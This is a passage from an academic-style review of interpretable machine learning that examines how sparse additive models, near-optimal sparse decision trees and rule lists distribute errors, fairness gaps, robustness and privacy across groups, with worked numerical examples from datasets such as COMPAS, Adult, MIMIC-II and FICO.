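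The runs without race are better matched. On Adult, removing race raises the overall loss by only 0.15% and the loss for white people by 0.02%, but the loss for Native Americans rises by 5.61%. They are about 1% of the data, so their extra loss adds only 0.04% to the total. This is the clearest case in the study of a small group losing accuracy while the average barely changes. But the result has no error margin, and people usually leave out race to make a model fairer, not to make it readable.

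These runs also help to test the explanation. If EBM-BF harms small groups because it gives race too little weight, removing race from EBM should harm the same groups by similar amounts. The two figures for Asian defendants on COMPAS are close (6.48% and 6.08%). For "Other" on Adult they are 19.05% and 1.04%, so most of the 19.05% increase must have another cause. Chang and colleagues suggest that Native American defendants did better under EBM-BF because it gave little weight to sex, and removing sex from EBM also lowered their loss. But there were only 11 people in this group, so chance alone could explain these results.

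Both versions produce the same kind of plots, so either would satisfy a requirement for interpretability. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of sparsity. It is relevant to interpretability only where people who want a readable model also insist on few variables, as they often do. Chang and colleagues could have tested interpretability directly by comparing EBM with boosted trees that can combine variables, which had nearly the same AUC on COMPAS (74.5% against 74.3% for EBM), but they give group losses only for the EBM variants.

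### How a sparse model can neglect a rare group

Sparse training can drop a variable that matters to only a few people, because including it barely reduces the average error. Correcting the predictions for a share g of the population by an amount δ reduces the mean squared error by gδ². A correction of 30 percentage points for 0.5% of people reduces the error by 0.00045, while a correction of 3 points for everyone reduces it by 0.0009. A greedy method therefore makes the 3-point correction first and may stop before it makes the 30-point one.

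Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, simulated a version of this with 400 people in four groups. When they dropped every feature that fewer than 2% of people had, the largest group kept 93.5% of its features on average and the smallest kept 70.8%. Accuracy was about the same for the two groups, at 73.4% and 72.7%, and overall accuracy rose from 68.8% with all the features to 71.7%. The smallest group had only 22 members, so its accuracy has a standard error of over 9 points. The simulation shows that a cut-off removes more of a minority's features, but it does not show that the minority then gets worse predictions.

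*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) found subgroups in every dataset it examined in which a variable's weight differs strongly from its weight in the whole population. A GAM without combined terms handles such cases badly even when it is dense. Its curve for race can raise or lower the prediction for everyone in a group by a fixed amount, but the model can't give that group its own curve for age or convictions. In a simulation in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024), three of 30 variables had three times as much weight in a group of 100 people as in a group of 300. Models that allowed only a fixed shift between the groups captured these differences poorly. Since EBM and EBM-BF share this limit, comparing them doesn't show how much it reduces accuracy. Adding curves for selected pairs of variables addresses the problem, but these curves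 take more effort to read.

Absorption is a separate problem, and it more clearly harms the people who inspect a model than the people it makes predictions about. EBM's plots for COMPAS show clear effects of race and sex, while EBM-BF's are flat or nearly flat. A reader could conclude that EBM-BF treats the groups alike, even though correlated variables may carry the same differences. If those variables carry the effect fully, the predictions don't change and only the explanation is misleading. Predictions get worse for people who don't fit the correlation, such as someone with few convictions in a group where most people have many.

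The density measure does not show when this has happened. On COMPAS, the density is 17.0 for EBM-BF, 17.2 for FLAM, which penalizes jumps in the curves, and 17.3 for a GAM made of smooth splines. The three are about equally accurate, but only EBM-BF's plot suggests that race has no effect. Even the dense EBM reaches just 18.3, because there are only six variables. FLAM and the spline model also differ on time in custody, which has no effect on risk in one and a strong effect in the other.

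In some sparse models, a small change in coding prevents the harm. Regressions that let a variable's effect differ by race usually take white people as the reference group and estimate how far each other group departs from them. *Regression with race-modifiers* shows that a lasso penalty then pulls every other group's estimates towards the white estimate. If the same model is coded differently, the penalty pulls all the groups towards a common estimate, and the result can be just as sparse.

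### An imputed value in intensive care

Chang and colleagues also looked at failures unrelated to demographic groups. MIMIC-II contains 24,508 intensive-care patients, and the task is to predict who will die. One variable, the P/F ratio, measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and low values are dangerous. Doctors often don't measure it in patients who seem to breathe well. The gaps were filled with the average of the measured values (332 in Chang and colleagues' version), so many fairly healthy patients appear to have a mediocre ratio.

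EBM's curve drops sharply at 332, and so does FLAM's. The spline model can't change that quickly, so it spreads the drop over 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk of patients there. Its AUC is 82.8%, compared with 83.4% for the other two. Since the spread across runs is 0.8 to 1.0 points, the problem would be hard to detect from accuracy alone.

The drop is spurious, because a ratio of 332 signals good health only when missing values are filled in with that number. EBM makes this flaw visible but still has it. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found that 60% of patients had an imputed ratio, which was 323.6 in their version. EBM gives patients whose measured ratio is near that value the same low risk as the healthy patients who were never measured. Editing the curve can't fix this, because both groups are at the same point on it. More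 sophisticated imputation spreads the error over ratios from 0 to 800, where it is harder to see. The better solution is to mark missing values as missing. Sparse models can do this too. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, did it with accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods.

A black box would probably learn the same error and make it harder to find. In another dataset, on pneumonia deaths, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate because it was normal, and the database stored the missing value as zero. EBM learned that a heart rate of zero is safest, and it added 0.22 to the log odds of death for rates between 38 and 125, where it had no data. If a hospital started recording normal heart rates, a healthy reading would raise a patient's predicted odds of dying by about 30% compared with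 a missing one. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make similar predictions. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem, but EBM's plot showed it clearly.

A smoother curve is sometimes safer for deciding whom to treat, even when it describes the data less faithfully. In the intensive-care data, EBM's curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, where doctors step up treatment. Both the spline model and FLAM miss these dips. The dips are real, but they reflect the treatment that patients above each level received. A hospital that used EBM to decide whom to treat could withhold care from patients whose risk is low only because they receive that care.

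A sharp feature in one model may also be an accident of training. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues approximated the Rashomon set of sparse GAMs on MIMIC-II and drew 10,000 models from it. Near 330, the curve for the P/F ratio jumped down in 7,012 of them and up in some of the others. The interval they examined held only about three patients, so the curve there can take almost any height with almost no loss of accuracy. An interval with so few patients can't be the one that contains Chen and colleagues' imputed values.

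### Sparse linear models in other settings

Later studies of sparse linear models have mixed results. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* trained point-based scores on samples of 500 people from Adult. With a fairly generous tolerance for error, every score with fewer than 20 non-zero weights predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, on average over five samples. Men in the data earn more, so an accurate model will tend to produce this gap. Among people who actually had high incomes, sparse scores could still favour women. On COMPAS, scores with five weights predicted reoffending at least 18.7 percentage points more often for African-Americans than for everyone else. These results show limits on how equal the predictions can be, but they don't show that any group suffers more errors.

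A sparsity penalty may also help the worst-off group. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) trained linear classifiers on image features from a neural network. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the lasso penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%. It also raised average accuracy from 78.5% to 81.9%, so this does not compare equally accurate models. A penalty that shrinks the weights without setting any to zero did nearly as well, at 76.7%, and neither penalty was consistently better across five datasets. The benefit seems to come from shrinking the weights, which keeps a classifier from fitting noise in a small group, rather than from having fewer weights.

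*Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults* studied prisons, where the decisions are closer to those that COMPAS informs. It found that a sparse lasso model predicted deaths about as well as the full model, and that including race and ethnicity made little difference. Among people who died within two years, the lasso model identified 40.1% of those who were Hispanic and 51.1% of those who were white, but the 95% intervals overlap. Without the same breakdown for the full model, there is no reason to attribute the gap to sparsity.

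Singh and Castillo's Catalan study is the only one of these to compare a sparse score with a black box of about equal accuracy, in this case boosted trees, group by group. The score had the smaller gap in false alarms. The largest gap between groups in missed reoffenders was about the same for both models, at 5.9 points for the score and 5.4 for the boosted trees, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

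## Every near-optimal sparse decision tree, listed and compared

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Each answer leads to another question or to a *leaf*, which holds the prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves, so a person can follow every path through it. Sparse trees provide the strongest argument that an interpretability constraint need not do harm, because researchers can now list all the near-optimal ones and examine them.

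### Why a simple accurate model probably exists

Finding the best sparse tree can take an enormous amount of computation, so analysts have little reason to try unless they expect to succeed. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a reason to expect success, based on the *Rashomon ratio*, which it defines as the share of all models in a class that belong to its Rashomon set. If the ratio is large, accurate models are common, and some of them may well be simple.

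This becomes a proof if we also assume that every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where the distance could be the share of people who get different predictions from the two. We can then pack the Rashomon set of the complex class with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit. Each ball contains a simple model, which must be accurate because the whole ball lies inside the set. There are therefore at least as many accurate simple models as balls. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider the assumption reasonable for trees, since shallow trees can approximate deeper ones.

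Rudin and her co-authors also explain why the set of near-optimal models should be large for decisions about bail, health or loans. These outcomes are noisy, so the measured loss varies more from sample to sample and complex models overfit more. Analysts notice the overfitting and move to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is nearly optimal. That move depends on the analysts as well as the data, and the share can grow just because the class is smaller.

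The set may also be large partly because there are too few cases. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) distinguishes multiplicity that shrinks with more data from structural multiplicity, which remains however large the sample. A fair and simple tree that ties with the best model on 500 cases may fall behind on 50,000.

When very different methods reach similar accuracy, it is a practical sign of a large Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues show this with credit histories that the scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black boxes. Boosted trees got 72.3% of test cases right, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and logistic regression 73.1%, and each figure varied by more than two points between test samples. A single tree with seven leaves got about 72%.

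Some of these equally accurate models depended on different inputs. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much of their credit people were using raised the losses by 3% and 23%, respectively. Similar accuracy across methods suggests that a simple model can replace a complex one, but the replacement may depend on different variables.

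Rudin and colleagues make their argument mainly for noisy tabular data. Even there, models that meet the closeness assumption can differ greatly on small groups. As with the ε/g bound, two models that disagree about 1% of all people could disagree about half of a group that makes up 2% of the population. A complex model that is fair to a small group may therefore be close to a simple model that is just as accurate but much less fair to that group.

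### How TreeFARMS lists the trees

With 20 yes-or-no features there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four, too many to check one by one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found a way to list the good ones without checking the rest. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores a tree t by

Obj(t) = error(t) + λH(t),

where error(t) is the share of training cases that the tree misclassifies, H(t) is its number of leaves and λ is the price of a leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest one. Here ε is a proportion of the best objective instead of an amount added to the loss.

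Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and an error of 30%. Its objective is 0.35, and with ε = 5% the limit is 0.3675. TreeFARMS first runs an older algorithm, GOSDT, to find this best tree and set the limit. It then builds trees from the top down. For each unfinished tree, it adds the errors in the leaves it won't split further to the penalty for all the leaves so far. Further growth can't reduce this sum. If an unfinished tree has six leaves and the ones it won't split further misclassify 31% of all cases, the sum is 0.37, which is over the limit, so the algorithm discards every tree that begins that way.

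Two refinements let the algorithm discard more candidate trees. Any tree must make the same prediction for people with identical features, so when their outcomes differ, the algorithm can count the unavoidable errors in advance. It also looks one split ahead, because any further split adds at least one more leaf.

Each question that survives splits the cases into two groups, and each group becomes a smaller problem. For each problem, TreeFARMS tries a leaf and then every remaining question. The limit for the subtree on one side of a split is the problem's limit minus the lowest possible objective on the other side. TreeFARMS then pairs left and right subtrees and keeps the pairs whose total objective is within the problem's limit. Many trees have the same objective, so the program stores them in groups to save memory. On the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and ε = 15%, there were still about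 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory, so analysts have to sample from a set of that size.

Trees in the same set can differ in accuracy because the objective also includes the number of leaves. In the example, a three-leaf tree can have an error as high as 33.75% and still belong to the set, while an eight-leaf tree could have an error as low as 27%. A matched comparison must therefore check accuracy separately.

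TreeFARMS also requires the analyst to choose ε in advance, and a large ε can produce billions of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after the first thousand and compare their fairness. At each question, SORTD joins the best left subtree to the best right subtree, then finds the next tree by replacing one of them with the next-best subtree on that side. It is up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

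Both algorithms can still take time exponential in the depth of the trees and the number of features. PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, avoids this by giving up the guarantee of a complete list. It finishes each partial tree with a quick heuristic and drops the branch if the result exceeds the limit. Because the heuristic may miss the best way to finish a tree, PRAXIS can drop a branch that belongs in the set. In tests, it still regularly recovered almost all of the trees. Its running time per tree in the set grows only polynomially. Heile and colleagues also note that retraining on resampled data, a common shortcut, misses many members of the set. Analysts who compare only a few retrained trees may therefore overlook many of the trees they could choose.

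### Good trees for one purpose at a time

In *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether searching complete lists of accurate sparse trees can replace methods that optimise directly for one criterion of trustworthiness, such as fairness, stability, robustness or privacy. They compared the trees with state-of-the-art methods of this kind on tabular datasets from high-stakes settings, using seven measures of trustworthiness. The Rashomon set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the specialised method.

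This is good evidence that sparsity seldom rules out a model that does well on a given criterion. The specialised methods had an advantage, since they trained for the property the study measured. Once the list exists, an analyst who wants a fairer tree can search it instead of designing a new training method.

However, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the study evaluated each property separately. The fairest tree may not be the most stable one. If there are seven independent tests and one tree in 20 passes any given test, about eight trees in ten billion pass all seven. A set of a million trees then probably contains none, while a set of 10¹² contains about 800. Real criteria are not independent. More trees pass every test when criteria favour the same trees, as two measures of fairness may, and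 fewer do when criteria conflict.

Robustness and privacy conflict in one respect. Hsu, Chen and colleagues show that a single sparse tree reveals little about its training data but is vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in the input. An institution with a varied collection of trees can respond to an attack by switching to one that still works. But the more trees it discloses, the more accurately an outsider can reconstruct the training data.

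A search through many trees also favours those that look good by chance. For a group of 200 people with a true error rate of 40%, the lowest of a million independent estimates would be about 17 percentage points too low, or almost five standard errors. Trees from one Rashomon set overlap heavily, so the actual bias is smaller, but an analyst still needs fresh data to check the chosen tree.

Choosing another model from the set may not help some people. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) argues that structural biases can cause all near-optimal models to rate certain qualified people as risky.

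### How sparsity narrows the range of fairness

Even if a good sparse model remains, the constraint may have removed better ones. Langlade and his co-authors measured what it removes in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*. They used a solver rather than listing models, and had it minimise one group's rate of positive predictions minus another's, within limits on model size and training error. This gives the model that most favours one group, and reversing the sign gives the model that most favours the other. Repeating both steps at each size limit shows how the range changes. The solver also proves that no permitted model lies outside the range, which could matter when a company claims that business necessity left it no fairer option.

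They set the tolerance as a share of the gap between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. If these errors were 15% and 22%, a 10% tolerance would allow an error of up to 15.7%.

The table gives their results for predicting which credit card customers in Taiwan will default. Each range runs from the model that is harshest on women to the one that is harshest on men. The figures are men's rate of predicted default minus women's, in percentage points, averaged over five samples of 500 people.

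| Tolerance | Scores with up to 15 weights | Scores with up to 9 weights | Diagrams with up to 7 questions | Diagrams with up to 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to 5.9 | no such score | −27.9 to 19.3 | −27.2 to 18.1 |
| 5% | −18.5 to 7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 | −28.0 to 20.0 | −27.3 to 19.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to 12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −29.2 to 20.2 |
| 20% | −23.6 to 13.7 | −17.6 to 5.3 | −33.0 to 24.4 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

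At the 10% tolerance, reducing the scores from 15 weights to 9 narrows the range from 33.5 points to 11.5. The gap for the score harshest on women falls from 21.5 points to 12.4, and scores that strongly favour women disappear. Near-equality is still possible, with an average gap of 0.9 points. The narrower range limits how bad the choice can be when an institution picks a score without looking at fairness.

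The figures don't support Langlade and colleagues' harsher conclusion that, with nine weights and a tolerance of 10% or less, discrimination against women is certifiably inevitable. The −0.9 is an average over five samples with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so at least one of the five values must be positive, meaning that in at least one sample some nine-weight score predicted default more often for men.

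The diagrams, which are flowcharts whose branches can rejoin, keep nearly all of their range under the sparsity limit. At the 1% tolerance, the range narrows only from 47.2 points to 45.3. But each question in these diagrams is a weighted sum of variables, so even a four-question diagram is hard to read. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of readability here, and the range narrows so little partly because the sparsity limit is a weak restriction.

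On COMPAS, sparsity and accuracy conflict more directly. Every score within the 1% tolerance had at least 14 non-zero weights, and scores with only five appeared at the 20% tolerance. The large racial gap in the five-weight scores' predictions was therefore found in a set that allows noticeably less accurate models.

All these gaps come from the training samples, and with 500 people some of their width is probably due to chance. One example score from the credit data got 84.2% of training cases right but only 80% of test cases. The table also compares rates of predicted default, not rates of error.

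Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, found a similar spread among rule sets on COMPAS. A rule set predicts reoffending if at least one of its if-then rules applies to the person. The near-optimal rule sets differed widely in how equally they treated people of different races and genders, and two with similar accuracy had very different gaps by race. But accuracy ranged from 56% to 65% across the near-optimal rule sets. In the version of the data that Chang and colleagues used, always predicting no reoffending would be right for 54.5% of people. The weakest rule sets hardly improve on that, so only comparisons between rule sets of similar accuracy are evidence about choosing among equally good models.

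### What the optimiser returns

A court or hospital that asks for a sparse tree will often run an optimiser and use the single tree it returns. That tree has the lowest objective value, but the objective includes a penalty for each leaf, which can make the tree a poor choice for a small group.

Suppose a group makes up a share g of the population and all its members reach the same leaf, whose prediction is wrong for a share r of them. Giving the group a leaf of its own with the opposite prediction changes its error rate from r to 1 − r. The overall error falls by g(2r − 1), and the price of the extra leaf is λ, so the split lowers the objective only if

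g(2r − 1) > λ.

With g = 2% and λ = 0.01, the split lowers the objective only if the existing leaf misclassifies more than 75% of the group.

In the earlier example, where the best tree has five leaves and an error of 30%, suppose r is 70%. A sixth leaf would reduce the group's error rate from 70% to 30% and the overall error from 30% to 29.2%. But it would raise the objective from 0.350 to 0.352, so the optimiser returns the five-leaf tree. TreeFARMS would also list the six-leaf tree, which is nearly as easy to read, because its objective is well within the limit of 0.3675.

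The penalty on each leaf can keep very small groups from getting their own leaf. At λ = 0.005, which Xin and colleagues used for COMPAS, a new leaf in a dataset of 6,172 people must correct at least 31 more predictions than it makes wrong. That version of the data contains 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. A separate leaf for the Asian defendants would outweigh the penalty only if the existing prediction was wrong for every one of them, and a leaf for the Native American defendants never would. A lower λ weakens this effect but produces larger trees.

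*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish and colleagues, 2025) studies trees that have identical decision boundaries but different structures. These trees make different variables look important and handle missing values differently, yet most optimisers choose among them arbitrarily.

When trees also differ in their predictions, the choice between them can affect many people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports an ambiguity of about 52% for a set of over two million sparse trees, meaning that more than half of the people had a prediction that depended on which tree was chosen. Two typical trees may disagree about far fewer people.

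Rudin and colleagues, who advocate sparse trees, write that in their experience users are rarely satisfied with the first model from a standard interpretable algorithm, because they can see its flaws. The researchers recommend that users explore the whole set of near-optimal models with tools such as TimberTrek, which displays the 1,365 best sparse trees for COMPAS. Flaws are easier to see in a sparse tree than in a black box, which is an advantage. But if a tree has a high error rate for a small group, its questions won't show it, and users will find it only if they measure errors by group.

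To show whether the default tree harms anyone, a study would need to match it with an unconstrained model and compare their errors by group. Rudin and colleagues' seven-leaf credit tree is as accurate as the black boxes, but they don't report errors by group. Hsu, Cao and colleagues tested the best trees from a search, and Langlade and colleagues compared sparse models with less sparse ones. The Catalan prison study matched a readable model with a black box and compared errors by group, but its readable model was a points score rather than a tree. None of these studies shows whether a default sparse tree distributes its errors better or worse than an equally accurate black box.

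An unconstrained training method also returns one of many good models, with no guarantee that it is fair. If the method's model class includes every sparse tree, the fairest model in that class is at least as fair as the fairest sparse tree at the same error limit. But analysts can't find that model by listing every near-optimal neural network, as they can with sparse trees. The interpretability constraint may therefore help an institution that searches the list for a fair tree and harm one that takes the first tree it gets.

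## Rule lists, alone and combined with a black box

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies to a case gives the prediction. It is a decision tree in which only one branch continues after each question. This makes it easier to follow than most trees, but it can describe fewer patterns.

### Missed cases and false alarms

In a *falling* rule list, the share of positive cases drops from each rule to the next. A doctor who uses one to predict deaths finds the patients in most danger under the first rule or two. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to trees. Wherever a question leads to a leaf on one side and to further questions on the other, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf beyond those questions. Unlike in a list, a question in a falling tree can also lead to further questions on both sides.

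Babbar and his co-authors' algorithm minimises training error plus a penalty for each question that has further questions on both sides, and it lists the near-optimal models much as TreeFARMS does. A penalty of 0.01 gives falling trees, while a penalty of 1 leaves only falling lists. They ran both versions on 21 datasets, with five random splits into training and test data, and averaged the results over all the models in each near-optimal set. The trees had lower error on 18 datasets. But the lists missed a larger share of the positive cases than the trees did on ten datasets, a smaller share on ten others, and the same share on one.

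The form of the lists explains why the direction varies. Each rule in this comparison tests a single yes-or-no feature and predicts positive if most of its cases are positive. Since the risk only falls down the list, all the positive predictions come first. The list therefore flags anyone who meets at least one of a few conditions. It can't flag people only when two conditions hold together, so it must flag too many or too few.

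Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have both features A and B, and another 200 have only A. The remaining 600 have a risk of 10%, and half of them have B. The table shows the best falling list and a falling tree for two sets of risks.

| Risk with both | Risk with only A | Model | People flagged | Total errors | Positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | List | Everyone with A | 206 | 60 of 314 (19%) |
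| 80% | 47% | Tree | Those with both | 194 | 154 of 314 (49%) |
| 53% | 10% | List | No one | 186 | 186 of 186 (100%) |
| 53% | 10% | Tree | Those with both | 174 | 80 of 186 (43%) |

In both situations the list makes 12 more errors per 1,000 people than the tree, but it misses far fewer positives in the first and far more in the second. On Monks2, an artificial puzzle, the real lists came close to the second situation and missed 93.8% of positives.

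The best real comparison uses reoffending records that the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) released for a forecasting contest. Its error rates are nearly equal.

| Model on the NIJ data | Error | Positives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with no falling requirement | 30.4% | 17.7% |
| Falling trees | 30.5% | 12.6% |
| Falling lists, one condition per rule | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| Falling lists, up to two conditions per rule | 31.1% | 12.1% |

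The lists with one condition per rule missed 5.7 points more of the reoffenders than the falling trees did. The standard deviation across the five splits was 1.0 point for the trees and 1.8 for the lists, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If half of 1,000 people reoffend, the trees would miss 63 reoffenders and wrongly flag 242 people, while the lists would miss about 92 and wrongly flag about 219. The lists are therefore worse for future victims but better for people whom a false alarm would keep in prison, and calling them worse overall requires a judgement about which error matters more.

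The last row shows that the list format itself doesn't cause the extra misses. These lists come from another program, which builds them by random sampling. With one condition per rule, the same program produced lists that missed 19.3% of positives, also with an error of 31.1%. A second condition lets a rule flag only the people who have both features. On a breast cancer dataset, adding the second condition reduced the share of missed positives from 22.1% to 6.8%, while error barely changed (8.1% against 8.2%). But it also makes explanations longer. On the NIJ data, the average positive case needed 4.3 decisions instead of 2.2.

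The falling requirement by itself seems to reduce misses. At the same error limit, falling trees missed fewer positives than unrestricted trees on 18 of the 21 datasets. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread across splits, and on some datasets the falling trees also had clearly lower error. But on the NIJ data the difference is 5.1 points at nearly equal error, and both spreads are below one point. Here an interpretability constraint shifted errors from missed positives to false positives, which a doctor or parole board worried about missing someone would want.

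We can't tell from the FICO credit data which way a list requirement shifts the errors. In the main comparison, the lists missed fewer positives than the falling trees (10.3% against 16.1%), but their error was two points higher (31.2% against 29.2%), so the models aren't well matched. The miss rates are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, Babbar and colleagues report that falling trees missed 35.1% of positives on the FICO data and falling lists missed 37.0%, which reverses the direction. They also report miss rates near 14% for trees on HELOC, another name for the FICO data, so they may have used two versions.

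The models above are all readable, so comparing them shows the effect of a stricter form of interpretability. Babbar and his co-authors also trained boosted trees, a black box, to predict deaths in intensive care. On data balanced between deaths and survivals, the falling list was 66% accurate, the best falling tree 71% and the boosted trees 73%. With the original measurements instead of yes-or-no features, the boosted trees reached 78%. The list is too much less accurate than the boosted trees for a matched comparison, and some of the loss comes from converting measurements into yes-or-no features, which the falling models need.

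The comparisons between trees and lists don't break errors down by demographic group. The requirement that each leaf contain at least 5% of the training cases could matter for small groups, because neither kind of model could have a separate rule for a group below that size.

### Changing one feature

Short rule lists can also be easy to fool. Hsu, Chen and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the list and can alter the recorded features of every case. In the simplest version of their theorem, each rule tests one yes-or-no feature and predicts the majority outcome among the cases it covers. Name the outcomes so that the first rule predicts negative. Let n be the number of cases and n₊ the number of positive ones, and let n̄₊ be the number of positive cases covered by rules that come before the first rule to predict positive. An adversary who changes one feature per case can then raise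 the error rate by at least

(n₊ − n̄₊) / n.

The following list, for 1,000 imaginary defendants, shows how this works.

| Rule | Prediction | People | Rearrested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If no prior arrests | No rearrest | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| 2. Else if under 25 | Rearrest | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 3. Else if employed | No rearrest | 250 | 90 | 160 |
| Everyone else | Rearrest | 150 | 100 | 100 |

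The list is right about 720 people. For example, it is right about a 22-year-old with a prior arrest who will be rearrested, because rule 2 applies. If the adversary deletes the prior arrest, rule 1 applies instead and the prediction is wrong. The list is also right about a 40-year-old with a prior arrest and a job who won't be rearrested, but changing the entry for "under 25" makes rule 2 apply, and the prediction is wrong.

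One of these two changes works on everyone who gets past rule 1, so all 400 correct predictions from rule 2 onwards can become wrong, and accuracy drops from 72% to 32%. The theorem guarantees only a 33-point drop, because 330 of the 410 people who are rearrested get past rule 1. The guarantee holds because a rule that predicts the majority outcome is right about at least as many people as it has positive cases. If rules can have up to l conditions and rule number I is the first to predict positive, the adversary may need up to l + I − 1 changes, with at most l to satisfy that rule and one to avoid each earlier rule.

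A falling list has the same weakness with the outcomes reversed. If it flags people who meet any one of five conditions, making one condition true will flag anyone.

The theorem treats all changes as equally easy, but a defendant who wants a better score can more easily get a job than become older. The result is most relevant where a clerk can mistype any field or an attacker can edit the records. If people can change only some features, the damage may be much smaller than the theorem suggests.

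The theorem also doesn't show that an unconstrained model would be less fragile, though in some cases it would be. Suppose three features each match the outcome perfectly. A rule list that uses only one of them is always right, but if someone changes that feature, the list is always wrong. A majority vote of the three is just as accurate and stays right when any one feature changes. More complex models don't always have this protection, however. A model that predicts positive when an odd number of features is present changes its prediction whenever any one of them changes. Hsu, Chen and their co-authors note that linear models have a similar weakness when many cases lie close to the boundary between the two predictions, and they cite research that found wider neural networks more vulnerable to attack. To settle the question, researchers would have to test a rule list and an equally accurate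 black box against the same attack.

The main experiments used sparse decision trees instead of rule lists. The researchers listed the near-optimal trees, found every permitted change to the cases that fooled the best tree, and tested the other trees on the altered cases. The more a tree's classifications of the original cases differed from the best tree's, the more accurate it usually was on the altered cases.

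When an institution switches trees after an attack, its accuracy on the altered cases can rise by no more than the share of those cases on which the two trees make different predictions. If they disagree on 10% of the altered cases, switching can regain at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. An adversary might target both trees at once, but the researchers argue that this takes a lot of computation and may be impossible if the trees differ enough.

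Hsu, Chen and colleagues also limit how much a single tree can reveal about its training data. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the tree's number of leaves. By their count, there are at most about 1.1 billion trees with five leaves and 20 yes-or-no features, so publishing one reveals at most about 30 bits. The features of 1,000 people take up 20,000 bits. The limit assumes that each leaf gives only a yes or a no, so a falling list that prints the risk beside each rule can reveal more.

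To test what many trees reveal together, the researchers built near-optimal trees from 100 records, then used a program to try to reconstruct the records from up to 200 of the trees. The program made fewer mistakes when the trees were chosen to be as different as possible than when they were all similar to the best one. For the same loss of privacy, robustness increased about twice as much on COMPAS as on the FICO data. The researchers suggest that institutions keep a varied set of models internally and publish only a few. They found the same trade-off between robustness and privacy with small neural networks, so an institution doesn't need interpretable models to switch models.

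### Who gets a readable decision

A *hybrid* model uses rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. One such model for COMPAS has three rules, which predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five priors, and no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with one to three priors. A random forest handles everyone else. None of the rules covers people under 24, so the youngest defendants always get a prediction they can't interpret.

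*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of inequality. A group's *interpretability coverage* is the share of its members whose predictions come from the rules. The *interpretability coverage disparity* is the highest coverage of any group minus the lowest. If predictions come from the rules for 70% of women and 45% of men, the disparity is 25 points, regardless of what is predicted for either group.

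They tested four training methods. HyRS and CRL start from a finished black box and look for good rules by making random changes. The other two are versions of HybridCORELS, which searches systematically and lets the analyst set the minimum share of cases the rules handle. One trains the black box before choosing the rules, and the other trains it afterwards. The three datasets were COMPAS (7,214 people), Adult (48,842) and a US employment survey (208,358). In each, they compared groups by age, gender and race.

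Each method had ten settings, and the researchers trained 1,001 models per setting, all but one on resampled data. They sorted the models into four bins by the share of cases the rules handled, and kept those whose training accuracy was within about 1% of the best in their bin. This shows well how models of similar accuracy vary by chance, though resampling finds only part of the Rashomon set.

Almost every combination of method, dataset and attribute showed substantial disparities in coverage. In several cases the disparity on test data was close to 100 percentage points, meaning the rules handled nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in another. With HyRS on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

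Disparities were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of the cases. The researchers found a statistically significant rise and fall in 67% to 89% of the settings they tested, depending on the method. They attribute this to the two parts of the model splitting the cases, but part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. If two groups are equally large and the rules handle 10% of all cases, coverage can't exceed 20% in either group, so the disparity is at most 20 points. The same limit applies at 90%. At 50%, the rules can handle every case in one group and none in the other. The limit constrains disparities less when one group is small, since the rules can cover all or none of its members without much effect on the total.

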